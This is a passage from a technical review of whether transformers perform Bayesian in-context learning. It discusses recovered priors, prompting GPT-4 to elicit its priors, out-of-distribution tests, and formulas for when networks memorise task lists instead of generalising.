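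The urn experiments produced a different disagreement. As the list grew, the recovered posterior shifted from memorising to generalising, but the network's forecasts within the same 16-item prompts did not. Aswadi and colleagues explain that the network is closer to the memorising predictor early in a sequence. If it generalises later in the same sequence, it is like the forecaster who changes priors between tosses, and no single prior over urns would describe it exactly.

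### Asking a language model repeatedly

It is unclear whether predictive Monte Carlo works for large language models. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use to study people's priors. They told GPT-4 the results of ten coin tosses and asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100. They divided its answer by 100, simulated ten tosses of a coin with that probability of heads, and asked again with the new results. They ran 100 chains of this kind for 12 rounds each.

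Suppose a coin's bias is drawn from the prior and the tosses are generated with that bias. If the model's answer is a random draw from its posterior given the tosses, the answer also follows the prior. The procedure therefore leaves this distribution unchanged, and under mild conditions the chains converge to it from any starting point.

GPT-4's answers drifted towards 0 and 100, which Zhu and Griffiths interpret as a U-shaped prior, like the one the method finds in people. They tested a recovered prior on new questions only for causal judgements. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the recovered prior raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.79 but slightly increased the typical error. These results are fairly weak support for the recovered prior over the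 uniform one.

The U shape for coins has a simpler possible explanation, which Cui and Yu (2025) describe in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* Suppose the model repeats the share of heads it has seen. The simulated tosses then move that share up or down at random until they are all heads or all tails, after which the share never changes. On average, *θ*(1 − *θ*) falls by a tenth each round, so after 12 rounds it is 28 per cent of its starting value. The chains would end up at the extremes even if the model had no prior favouring extreme coins.

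Cui and Yu therefore started chains from different numbers of heads. Chains that sample from a posterior should settle into the same distribution wherever they start, but if a model repeats the observed share, its chains should finish at all heads more often when they start with more heads. GPT-4o-mini showed this second pattern. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled into a hump around 0.5 regardless of the starting point, while those from GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads. These models all date from 2024, and the test did not include the original GPT-4, whose U-shaped result therefore remains ambiguous.

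A chain can forget its starting point and still settle into a distribution other than the prior. Suppose a forecaster with a uniform prior always reports its posterior mean, which is (*k* + 1)/12 after *k* heads in ten tosses. Its chains forget their starting points, but its answers form a hump around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior. The humps for the two Claude models could have arisen this way.

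*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check, without using chains, whether a language model uses the prior it states when asked. The method fits the parameters of a second model, such as a linear one, to the language model's predictions. The experimenter has to choose the kind of model in advance, and if the language model uses another kind, the fitted parameters may not describe its prior.

### The same problem in people

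Psychologists who infer priors from behaviour also have to separate them from likelihoods. Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) explain in *PriorProbe* that different combinations of the two can produce indistinguishable behaviour. Someone who often calls an ambiguous face angry may expect anger to be common, or may think that angry people often look like that. Iterated learning does not avoid this problem, because the experimenter chooses the likelihood that generates each new stimulus, and the recovered prior may be wrong if participants assume a different likelihood.

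Yan and colleagues try to measure both the prior and the likelihood by alternating two kinds of question. Participants choose which of two faces better shows a given emotion, and then which of two emotions better describes the chosen face.

A person's loss function, meaning how they weigh errors and effort, is also unknown. Someone who consistently throws short of a target may expect targets to be close, or may be saving effort. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) shows that priors and loss functions can be hard to separate in such tasks. It also warns against assuming that participants share the experimenter's prior, since people's expectations may match neither the experiment nor their natural environment.

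Small regression networks avoid part of this problem because the experimenters choose the training loss and the noise. Language models are more like human participants in this respect. When one answers a question about coins with a single number, nobody knows whether that number is a posterior mean, the most likely value or a random draw, and each possibility implies a different prior.

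## Does a prior fixed in advance predict what the model does on new prompts?

A prior that researchers fit to a network's outputs will usually match those outputs, so the match is weak evidence that the network is Bayesian with respect to that prior. A harder test is to write down the prior first, calculate the Bayesian forecasts for new prompts, and only then run the network on them.

The simplest setup is to draw a new task for every training sequence. There is then no finite list of tasks to memorise, and the training mixture is the same as the distribution that generates the tasks, so there is only one prior to test.

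### A new task for every sequence

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, ran an early version of this test with regression vectors of ten numbers. The first number was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian. The exact Bayesian forecast is a weighted average of two predictors, one for each value of the first number, and the weights change as examples are added to the prompt. A 12-layer transformer's errors almost exactly matched the Bayesian forecast's errors at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues also queried the network on 20 further inputs to work out the regression vectors implied by its answers, and these almost exactly matched the Bayesian forecast's vectors at every prompt length.

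They also changed the prior and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. The tasks were sums of sine and cosine waves. On short prompts, the network favoured whichever frequencies were more common in training, low or high, and favoured none if all were equally common.

Wakayama and Suzuki pretrained a GPT-2-style network on a mix of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which the exact Bayesian forecast has a formula. With enough pretraining, the network closely tracked that forecast. After a few examples in the prompt, it did nearly as well as a predictor given the task's family. The remaining gap from the Bayesian forecast shrank broadly as their bound predicts. A curve using both the length and the number of training prompts explained 91 per cent of the variation in that gap, while curves using only one explained 3 per cent or less.

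These comparisons mostly use prompts like those in training. *Learning Source Structure* also covers unusual prompts. In its main experiments, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values. The two values follow separate Markov chains, so each depends only on its own previous value. Every training sequence has new chains, but the table that matches symbols to pairs stays fixed.

The first unusual test scrambles the 64 symbols. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior still interprets each symbol as the old pair and fits two separate chains that no longer exist, so it keeps losing about 2.3 bits per symbol however long the sequence is. The second test replaces one or both chains after 256 symbols without warning. Replacing both should add twice as much loss as replacing one.

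| Quantity, in bits | Bayesian prediction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total saved over 256 tosses by a prior on two coins instead of a uniform prior | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Avoidable loss per symbol after 1,024 scrambled symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss per symbol, at symbol 1,024, from replacing both chains | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saved per symbol by using the order of the earlier symbols, after 64 symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |

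The scrambled symbols are the strongest evidence. Training did not reward the network for handling them this way, yet it made the same serious mistake as the Bayesian predictor. The replaced chains are weaker evidence, because any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way will show the doubling. The last row comes from a different source, in which all the symbols share an unknown set of base frequencies. Both figures in that row have a standard error of nearly 0.03.

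Two-layer networks matched the exact Bayesian poorly when the table of pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. With 16 symbols, the exact Bayesian's avoidable loss after 1,024 symbols was 0.038 bits. The two-layer networks lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits, slightly more than the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits. Judged only by average loss, the two-layer networks could be described as roughly Bayesian with a prior that leaves out the pairs, but the experiment was designed to test a prior that includes them.

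### Choosing between kinds of rule

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. Each sequence in its experiments contains input-output pairs from a hidden function on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around after 15. Otherwise it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping.

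A Bayesian has to infer whether the function is a rotation or an arbitrary mapping. The first pair doesn't help, because every output is equally likely under both. The second pair's output is certain if the function is a rotation, but has a probability of only 1/15 under an arbitrary mapping. If the second pair fits a rotation, the odds in favor of a rotation become 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A third fitting pair raises the probability to 0.995.

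Dalal and colleagues measured the average difference between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the Bayesian forecast. The difference was 0.12 bits for a network with 2.8 million parameters and 0.008 bits for one with 25 million. Two different forecasts can have the same entropy, so they also calculated the probability of a rotation implied by the smaller network's forecasts. That probability was off by 0.04 on average.

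The next experiment replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols whose meanings changed from sequence to sequence, and put a key to the meanings at the start of each sequence. The Bayesian forecast is the same apart from the labels. The small network's error rose to 1.28 bits, and the error of a network with 316 million parameters was only slightly lower, at 1.17 bits. When the symbols' meanings stayed fixed across sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the symbols themselves were not the obstacle. A network trained only to read the key was always right, but one that had to read the key and then add was right 18.6 per cent of the time.

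An exact Bayesian whose prior gave rotations no weight would also have an average error of about 1.28 bits. The failed network had learned what such a Bayesian knows, that a one-to-one mapping never uses the same output twice. It failed because it lacked a way to compute the answer, even though its training data contained as many rotations as before. A prior without rotations, fitted to the network's outputs afterwards, could match them well enough for someone to call the network Bayesian, but it would not explain the failure.

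Other rules gave mixed results. The small network recognised mappings that swap symbols in pairs, with an error of about 0.01 bits even when the symbols changed meaning. It could also distinguish these mappings from ones that move symbols around in threes, with an entropy error of 0.08 bits but an error of only about 0.001 in the implied probability of each kind. It failed on rules that multiply and then add, with an error of 1.11 bits even with ordinary numbers, and the 25-million-parameter network did no better.

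Dalal and colleagues also gave the pair-swapping task to language models from 2024 and 2025. The best, GPT-4o, was off by 0.18 on the implied probability of a pair-swapping mapping. This is a poor test of a fixed prior because the prompt said only that the function was one-to-one, so the models had no reason to start from even odds.

### New inputs for the same prior

In regression, the prior is over the vector *w*, not the inputs. Together with the noise level, it determines the Bayesian prediction for any set of inputs, including inputs far larger than any in training. With a standard Gaussian prior and a noise variance of 0.25, one example with input 1 and output 1 gives the estimate of 0.80 seen earlier. With input 3 and output 3, the estimate is 0.97, because the noise matters less when the inputs are large. A network with this prior should produce both estimates.

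The simplest attention networks cannot. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyse a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step of an ordinary transformer. For *m* examples and a new input *x*, its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{m}\, x^\top A\, X^\top y$$

where training sets the matrix *A*, which then stays the same for every prompt. Without noise, *y* = *Xw*, so the layer's implied estimate of *w* is *A*(*X*ᵀ*X*/*m*)*w*. With standard inputs and a long prompt, *X*ᵀ*X*/*m* is close to the identity matrix, so a suitable *A* recovers *w*. If all the inputs double, *X*ᵀ*X*/*m* quadruples, and the estimate is four times too large.

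No prior over *w* can explain that error. If the prior allows the true vector, the Bayesian estimate approaches it with enough examples, whatever the scale of the inputs. The prior has to allow it here, because the same layer finds the vector when the inputs are their usual size.

For full transformers, the evidence is mixed. Kwon and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Garg and colleagues in which a transformer stayed close to least squares under several kinds of shift. But *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* cites 2023 experiments by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed. It suggests that their training inputs were not varied enough, and reports a noisy improvement with more varied inputs. More varied inputs leave the prior over *w* unchanged, so if they change how a network generalises, the prior cannot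 be the whole explanation.

Wakayama and Suzuki prove that when the distribution of prompts changes, a network's average squared distance from the Bayesian prediction changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions. The constant depends on how smooth the network and the Bayesian predictor are. This bound rules out a sudden jump in error after a tiny shift, but it doesn't determine how large the error will be after a big one.

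### Vectors that training never included

A prior also determines how much weight a predictor should give a surprisingly large output. Suppose the noise variance is again 0.25, and the only example has input 1 and output 10. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives an estimate of 8. A Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance gives about 9.9, because its heavier tails assign more probability to large vectors.

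Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, trained networks on Gaussian and heavier-tailed priors with equal variance, using a new task each time, and tested them all on vectors shifted away from zero. Networks trained on the Gaussian did best for small shifts, and those trained on heavier tails did best for large ones. This matches their theory, which bounds the Bayesian predictor's error using a term that depends on log(1/π(*w*)), where π(*w*) is the prior density at the true vector. That term grows with the square of the vector's length under a Gaussian, but only with the logarithm of the length under a Student-t.

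The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when the networks trained on a short list of tasks. Azizian and Hasan also compared the networks with one another, not with the exact forecast for each prior. So their result confirms only the direction of the effect, a much weaker test than the matches to within 0.01 bits on scrambled symbols.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* describes what happens when the prior, unlike the one in those experiments, gives some vectors no weight. The training vectors had ten entries and length 1, so they lay on a sphere, and all came from a cap around one pole. The networks then had to handle vectors from the rest of the sphere. They did badly there when the cap was narrow, but about equally well everywhere once it reached about 120° from the pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, this change came at about 135°.

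The noisy version is a better test of the Bayesian account. Without noise, a long prompt from outside the cap has zero probability under the prior, so the account makes no prediction to test. With noise, the posterior concentrates near the vector in the cap that is closest to the true one. If the cap reaches 135° and the true vector is at 175°, the closest allowed vector is 40° away, which adds about 0.47 to the expected squared error. The networks' error was much lower than this prior implies, so their predictions were not Bayesian with respect to the prior they were trained on.

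Part of the reason may be that training hardly penalised the models for assuming the whole sphere, since in ten dimensions a cap of 135° covers more than 99 per cent of it. But coverage can't be the full explanation, because in three dimensions a cap of 120° leaves out a quarter of the sphere, and the threshold without noise was still about 120°.

A uniform prior over the whole sphere would fit these results, but it rules out vectors shorter than 1, which networks trained on caps of 45° or more also handled. A prior over the solid ball inside the sphere would allow these vectors, but it would be chosen after seeing the result. The paper leaves open which prior would produce the networks' behaviour.

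Kwon and colleagues studied a case where the replacement prior is easier to find. Suppose each training vector lies on one of two perpendicular axes, and the test vector lies halfway between them. With noisy examples and a long prompt, an exact Bayesian settles on one axis and misses half of the vector's squared length. They prove that the trained linear layer instead gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error for a test vector at any angle between the axes, if the prompts are long enough. In their experiments, a GPT-2 model also succeeded at every angle. When training used only one axis, the layer's error depended on the test vector's angle.

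The linear layer succeeds because its squared-error loss depends on the training vectors only through their covariance. A Gaussian spread over the whole plane has the same covariance as vectors confined to the two axes, so the loss is the same under both priors. This fits Turnbull and Simon's suggestion that networks first learn the mean and covariance of their tasks. GPT-2 is not limited to the covariance, so its success needs some further explanation.

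Panwar and colleagues saw similar behaviour with whole families of functions. Each family used ten of 55 possible terms, such as the product of two input coordinates, which allows about 29 billion families. They trained networks on up to 5,000 of them. Networks trained on enough families did as well on unseen families as on the ones in training, although a Bayesian with the training prior would rule the unseen ones out.

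### What to conclude from a failure

One response to these failures is that a transformer is Bayesian only on prompts like those it trained on. There is theory behind this. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the error on new tasks by the sum of two terms. One reflects how well the Bayesian forecast itself does on those tasks. The other reflects the network's departure from that forecast, and is

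$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2 + 1)\,\mathcal{E}}$$

Here *R* limits the size of the functions, 𝓔 is the network's extra loss on the training distribution, and χ² measures how far the new tasks are from the training tasks. Shifting a standard Gaussian by one standard deviation multiplies the square root by 1.6, and a shift of three multiplies it by 90. If the training prior gives some of the new tasks no weight, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

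So it is reasonable to expect Bayesian behaviour only near the training distribution. But this restriction removes much of the prior's interest, because we can already predict what a good network will do on training prompts from the minimum-loss argument. "Near" must also be defined in advance, or else any failure can be dismissed as too far from the training distribution. And the restriction is too cautious for the scrambled symbols, where the network followed the training prior on sequences that looked nothing like its training data.

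The other response is that the fitted prior only summarized the prompts people had tried. The experiments on the sphere support this view, since each new kind of test vector required a different prior. The same concern applies to the networks that resemble ridge regression, because Raventós and colleagues varied the task vectors in several ways but always drew the inputs from the training distribution. The recovered posterior that matched neither reference on new tasks also suggests that a good fit on some prompts may not extend to others.

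If a network fails on new regression vectors but the inputs are of the usual kind, a different prior may fit, and researchers can test it on further vectors. A new prior won't help much when only the inputs have changed, because on long prompts every prior that allows the true vector leads to nearly the same prediction. A network that gets the regression vector *w* wrong by a factor of four when its inputs double is therefore not Bayesian with respect to any prior over regression vectors.

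## Can one say before training which prior a model will end up with?

When every training sequence has a new task, anyone can name the prior before training starts. When the tasks come from a finite list, there are two candidates, and researchers have mostly found out which one a network follows by training it and checking. Predicting the prior would mean working it out beforehand from the list of tasks, the network and the length of training.

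### The prior depends on when training stops

One obstacle is transient generalisation, since the prior that fits a network can change during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described this pattern in image classification. The transformers were trained on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by one more character to label. Three of the eight were always the same character as the one to be labelled, so the network could copy their label. But each of the 1,600 characters kept its label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels and ignore the eight examples.

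To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues gave the network sequences in which two characters were randomly labelled 0 and 1, so that only copying would work. Accuracy on this test rose and later collapsed, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped training the same set-up after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so they saw no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper networks lost the ability to copy about as quickly as shallow ones. Having more characters to memorise slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

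Carroll and colleagues followed the regression version closely. They trained two-layer networks for 150,000 steps on lists of different lengths and recorded when each network had its lowest error on new Gaussian tasks:

| Tasks in the list | Step with the lowest error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |
| 512 | 34,400 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 |
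| 4,096 | 150,000 (the end of training) |

With 128 tasks, the network's prior would appear roughly Gaussian if training stopped at step 14,700, but would appear to be the task list if training stopped at step 150,000.

Carroll and colleagues also checked whether the memorising predictor and ridge were the right things to compare. They collected the predictions of all their networks throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The first direction tracked general progress in training. The second largely matched the difference between the two predictors, even though neither was included in the analysis. The two directions explained only 27.5 per cent of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth curves from random drift. Carroll and colleagues trust the result because the curves turn at the same points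 in training as the error on new tasks.

### A formula for the balance

Wurgaft and colleagues try to calculate how far a network has moved from one predictor to the other. In their weighted average of the two, the memorising predictor has weight *p*. Their formula for the log odds of memorising is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

*N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. The last term is a penalty for the memorising predictor's extra complexity, and α, β and γ are constants that have to be fitted.

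The formula applies Bayes' rule to predictors instead of tasks. The posterior log odds between two hypotheses are the log of their prior odds plus the evidence from the data. An ideal learner would gain Δ*L* of evidence for memorising from each training sequence, or *N*Δ*L* in total. Real networks learn less efficiently. Their excess loss at step *n* typically falls as a power law, *A*/*n*^α, and its sum over *N* steps grows like *N*^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues use this sum, suitably scaled, as the effective number of sequences.

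The penalty comes from the prior that favours simple predictors, which gives a predictor *Q* a probability proportional to 2 to the power −*K*(*Q*)^β, where *K*(*Q*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The memorising predictor needs a longer program because it has to store the task list. The penalty is therefore

$$\Delta K^{\beta} = \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

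Suppose α is 0.5, the penalty is 20, and the evidence for memorising has reached 10 after 10,000 steps. The log odds of memorising are −10, so the network generalises almost completely. Doubling the evidence takes four times as much training, so the two predictors have equal weight at 40,000 steps. The weight on memorising changes mostly around that point, rising from 0.26 at 36,000 steps to 0.73 at 44,000.

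Setting the log odds to zero gives the training time at which the network is halfway between the two predictors:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list delays this point because it takes more storage and because it reduces the memorising predictor's advantage over ridge. If α and β are both 0.5 and the stored list accounts for nearly all of the memorising predictor's complexity, doubling the list multiplies the penalty by √2, which alone doubles *N*\*. If Δ*L* also halves, *N*\* rises eightfold. The formula therefore predicts that the time to memorise grows faster than the list.

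The derivation has a gap. Wurgaft and colleagues get the effective number of sequences by dividing by the average loss of the predictor in question. Taken literally, this gives each predictor its own effective number, so the losses cancel out of the log odds and nothing would cause a switch to memorising. They avoid this by treating γ as one constant shared by both predictors. That choice is reasonable, but it means most of the support for the formula has to come from how well it fits.

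### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on draws from urns, and on a classification task similar to the one with handwritten characters. For each combination of network width, prompt length and task dimension, they trained a network on each of 11 lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They fitted a single set of values for α, β and γ to all 11 training runs, using 80 per cent of the combinations of list length and training time and holding back the rest. They did this for 72 such sets of runs.

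The formula's forecasts closely matched the networks' forecasts. The average R² was 0.97 in regression, the average agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns.

The regression figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the memorising predictor and ridge make nearly the same forecast once the prompt has enough examples, so almost any mixture of them would fit those forecasts. A better test uses the network's position between the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues measured separately and did not use in the fitting. The correlation between this position and the formula's weight *p* was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings. The formula needs only three numbers, whereas an earlier method that estimated a separate weight for every list length and training time would have needed more than 900 for many of these sets of runs.

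Those three numbers still have to come from trained networks. The held-back results belong to the same set of runs as the fitted ones, so predicting them is closer to interpolation than to forecasting what a new kind of network will do. β fell exponentially with network width, meaning that wider networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. If this holds generally, experimenters could fit β on narrow networks and extrapolate to a wide one before training it. The constant α is supposed to describe how the training loss falls, so it could also be checked independently, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to the networks' forecasts.

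The formula for memorisation time has had only a limited test, with urns holding eight kinds of ball. The networks needed 2 million training steps for a list of 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The time grew faster than the list, as predicted, but in these two longest runs memorisation took longer than the formula predicts.

The result also required a learning rate that fell during training. With a constant rate, the networks stopped short of the memorising predictor, which contradicts the formula if memorising has the lower loss. In regression, a falling rate fixed this when it followed 500 steps of warm-up, during which the rate rises from zero, but not when it followed 5,000. Warm-up changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the two predictors, so a theory based on those two quantities would not predict its effect.

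Regression experiments don't clearly support the predicted growth in time. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, an eightfold increase in the number of tasks, from 16 to 128, delayed the turn only by a factor of 5.7. Raventós and colleagues found even slower growth. These figures give the time when a network begins to turn away from ridge, while the formula gives the halfway point, so they don't contradict the formula, but they don't confirm it either.

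### Measuring complexity

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it. They wrote each predictor as a Python program, added any stored data such as the task list, compressed the result with each of four standard tools, and took the smallest size. They acknowledge that this estimate ignores how some operations are easier for a transformer than others.

For the task list, the estimate is probably also far from the true Kolmogorov complexity. Computers normally produce random tasks with a pseudorandom generator, which outputs the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A short program containing the generator and the seed could therefore recreate the whole list, whether it had 64 tasks or 64,000, so by the strict definition memorising a longer list would hardly be more complex. The compression programs overestimate the complexity because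 they can't find the seed, and presumably a transformer can't either. The formula may work because compression programs and neural networks fail to detect similar kinds of patterns. In that case, the prior would be an empirical guess about networks rather than a consequence of algorithmic information theory.

The estimate also failed in one group of experiments. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the two programs compressed to about the same size, and for short lists their losses were also close. The formula therefore predicted no strong preference for either program, but the networks clearly memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in these three conditions only. This made the fit good, although the formula still gave memorising too little weight for some short lists. They disclose the change and explain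 that copying a label from the prompt may be harder for a transformer than memorising a few items, but they adjusted the prior after seeing the behaviour it was meant to explain.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested the formula only on prompts from the training tasks. Earlier results suggest caution about new tasks, where the two predictors differ most, because the posterior recovered from one regression network matched neither predictor on prompts from new tasks. The formula also leaves out the start of training, when networks resemble neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues begin applying it once a network's forecasts are close enough to some mixture of the two, using a cut-off they chose by judgement.

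### Simplicity without program length

Carroll and colleagues explain transient generalisation with a similar trade-off, but they measure complexity in the network itself. Their account draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies Bayesian inference over a model's weights when many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Let *u* be a setting of the weights that implements ridge and *v* one that implements the memorising predictor. After *n* samples, the log odds in favour of the region around *u* are approximately

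$$\log\frac{P(u)}{P(v)} \approx n\,(\ell_v - \ell_u) + (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n$$

Here ℓ is the loss and λ is the local learning coefficient, roughly the number of weights that a solution depends on. Solutions that tolerate many small changes to the weights have a low λ. If ridge has a higher loss but a lower λ, it is favored while *n* is small, because log *n* is then large relative to *n*. With a gap of 100 in λ and 0.001 in loss, for example, ridge is favored until about 1.4 million samples. Halving the gap in loss moves the switch away from ridge to about 3 million.

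To estimate λ, Carroll and colleagues nudged the weights of trained networks and measured how much the loss increased. Among networks that had memorised their lists, λ rose with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge at about the number where transient generalisation began, as the explanation requires. But λ unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks had only partly memorised their lists.

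This measure of complexity suits networks better than the size of a compressed Python program, but it is less useful for prediction. Carroll and colleagues can estimate λ for memorising only in a network that has already memorised. For long lists, the networks keep using ridge regression, so there is no memorising network to measure. The theory also describes Bayesian inference over weights, whereas an optimiser follows a single path through them, so Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance.

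Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect simplicity to the training loss. A forecaster can compress a sequence by encoding each item according to its current forecast, which takes −log₂ *q* bits for an item with forecast probability *q*. The total number of bits equals the loss that a transformer minimises when it trains on next-item prediction. For heads, heads, tails, heads, a forecaster with a uniform prior over coins needs 4.32 bits. One who already knows that the bias is 0.75 needs 3.25, which is 1.07 fewer, because they don't have to learn about the coin from the tosses.

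A learner keeps this quantity low by inferring a simple model quickly. To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same network in two ways, either to predict the next unseen example or to reproduce an example already in the prompt. The network trained on unseen examples did better after short prompts. When fitting noisy lines and cubic curves, the one trained to reproduce examples used needlessly complicated polynomials.

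Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work by Elmoznino and colleagues as reaching a conclusion similar to theirs, but it concerns a different kind of simplicity. Elmoznino and colleagues' argument applies to the model a network infers from its prompt, not to the procedure the network uses to infer it, and memorising and ridge are two such procedures. On a finite list of tasks, the memorising predictor compresses the training sequences better than ridge does, so the argument on its own favours memorising.

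Ridge is favoured only if the length of the procedure's description also counts. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a complete compression of the data would include that length. Memorising would then be favoured once its saving of *N*Δ*L* exceeded the length needed to store the list, which is Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with α = 0 and β = γ = 1. But ordinary training doesn't penalise long procedures, so any preference for short ones has to come from the network or the optimiser. The network's design clearly matters, because when Elmoznino and colleagues trained several architectures on the same data with the same objective, the best design for one task was often not the best for another.

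### Does a prior over predictors answer the objection?

The objection to calling a network's prior Gaussian was that theorists could choose the prior after seeing what the network did. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula removes much of this freedom. Once its three constants are fixed, it gives the balance between the two predictors for every list length and every stage of training, and it could easily have been wrong. The claim that the network has a Gaussian prior then follows from the formula under some conditions and is false under others.

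Some of the freedom reappears in the prior over predictors, because nothing in the theory determines the constant β. At 32 bits per number, a list of 256 tasks with eight numbers each takes up 65,536 bits. The penalty for storing it would be about 45,000 nats with β = 1, the value in the standard theory, and 177 with β = 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the formula fails without β because it then penalises complexity far too heavily. The choice of hypotheses also came from looking at trained networks. A prior that favoured simple predictors in general would have to cover many others, including least squares, which is even simpler than ridge.

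Elmoznino and colleagues object to this kind of explanation in general. On the Bayesian account, training turns some initial prior over models into the prior that the network uses on its prompts. Nobody defines the initial prior, so when a network generalises unexpectedly, a theorist can say that the initial prior "had the right kind of structure". Elmoznino and colleagues call such explanations "just-so stories" and prefer explanations based on the network's architecture and training objective, which experimenters control. But if nobody measures an architecture's biases separately, a theorist can attribute any result to them just as easily. Compressed code size has its faults, but one can at least measure it without looking at the network.

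The three lists of 256 tasks that Turnbull and Simon used would make a good test of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, because networks trained on them began to memorise at very different times. Ridge's expected loss depends only on the tasks' mean and covariance, which the lists share, so ridge does equally well on all three. The formula can therefore explain the different times only if the memorising predictor's loss or the compressed size of the list differs substantially between lists. Both are easy to calculate without training a network. If neither differs enough, the formula is missing something that affects when networks memorise.

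### A race between circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) explains whether a transformer memorises or generalises without using a prior over predictors. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed list of ten-state Markov chains and traced which parts of the network produced its predictions.

All the networks began by predicting each state from how often it had appeared in the sequence so far. From there they could improve in two ways:

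- The generalising circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off which states followed them. It works for any chain.
- The memorising circuit summarises the whole sequence as a list of numbers, called a task vector, which a later layer converts into the transition probabilities of a stored chain.

Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network's forecasts then followed the first chain. Their analysis also suggests that the vector represents something close to a posterior over the listed chains, meaning how probable each one is given the sequence. This is unusually direct evidence for the task-list prior because it comes from inside the network.

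With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising, but with more, they developed the generalising circuit first. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between the two circuits. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows. Whichever circuit first makes useful forecasts gains influence over the output, which weakens the training signal to the other. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit prevails, even if the other would have been better in the end.

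Two experiments tested this by changing how quickly the network learned to generalise or memorise. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain that generated its input raised the threshold about tenfold.

The first of these experiments is a problem for explanations based only on loss and complexity. Slowing one circuit leaves both predictors' training loss and code unchanged, but it changes which predictor the network learns at a given list length. Wurgaft and colleagues could not have predicted this result from Δ*L* and Δ*K*, though they could account for it afterwards by refitting their constants, which they say depend on how the network learns.

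Chance also matters near the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some developed the generalising circuit early, and others had not developed it after 50,000 steps. So with 94 chains, one can predict at best the odds of each prior from the training conditions. The outcome is much more predictable far from the threshold.

### Does generalisation last?

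The race determines what a network learns first, but researchers disagree about whether a network that generalises will keep doing so if training continues. Raventós and colleagues reported that it will if task diversity is above the threshold, where more training brought the predictions closer to those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this. Their regression networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks still generalised after 100,000 steps, but the predictions were moving slowly towards those of the memorising predictor.

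Both observations can be correct, because the two groups measured different things. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance from ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues measured a relative distance, which compares how far the network's predictions *h* are from ridge's predictions *g* and from the memorising predictor's predictions *m*:

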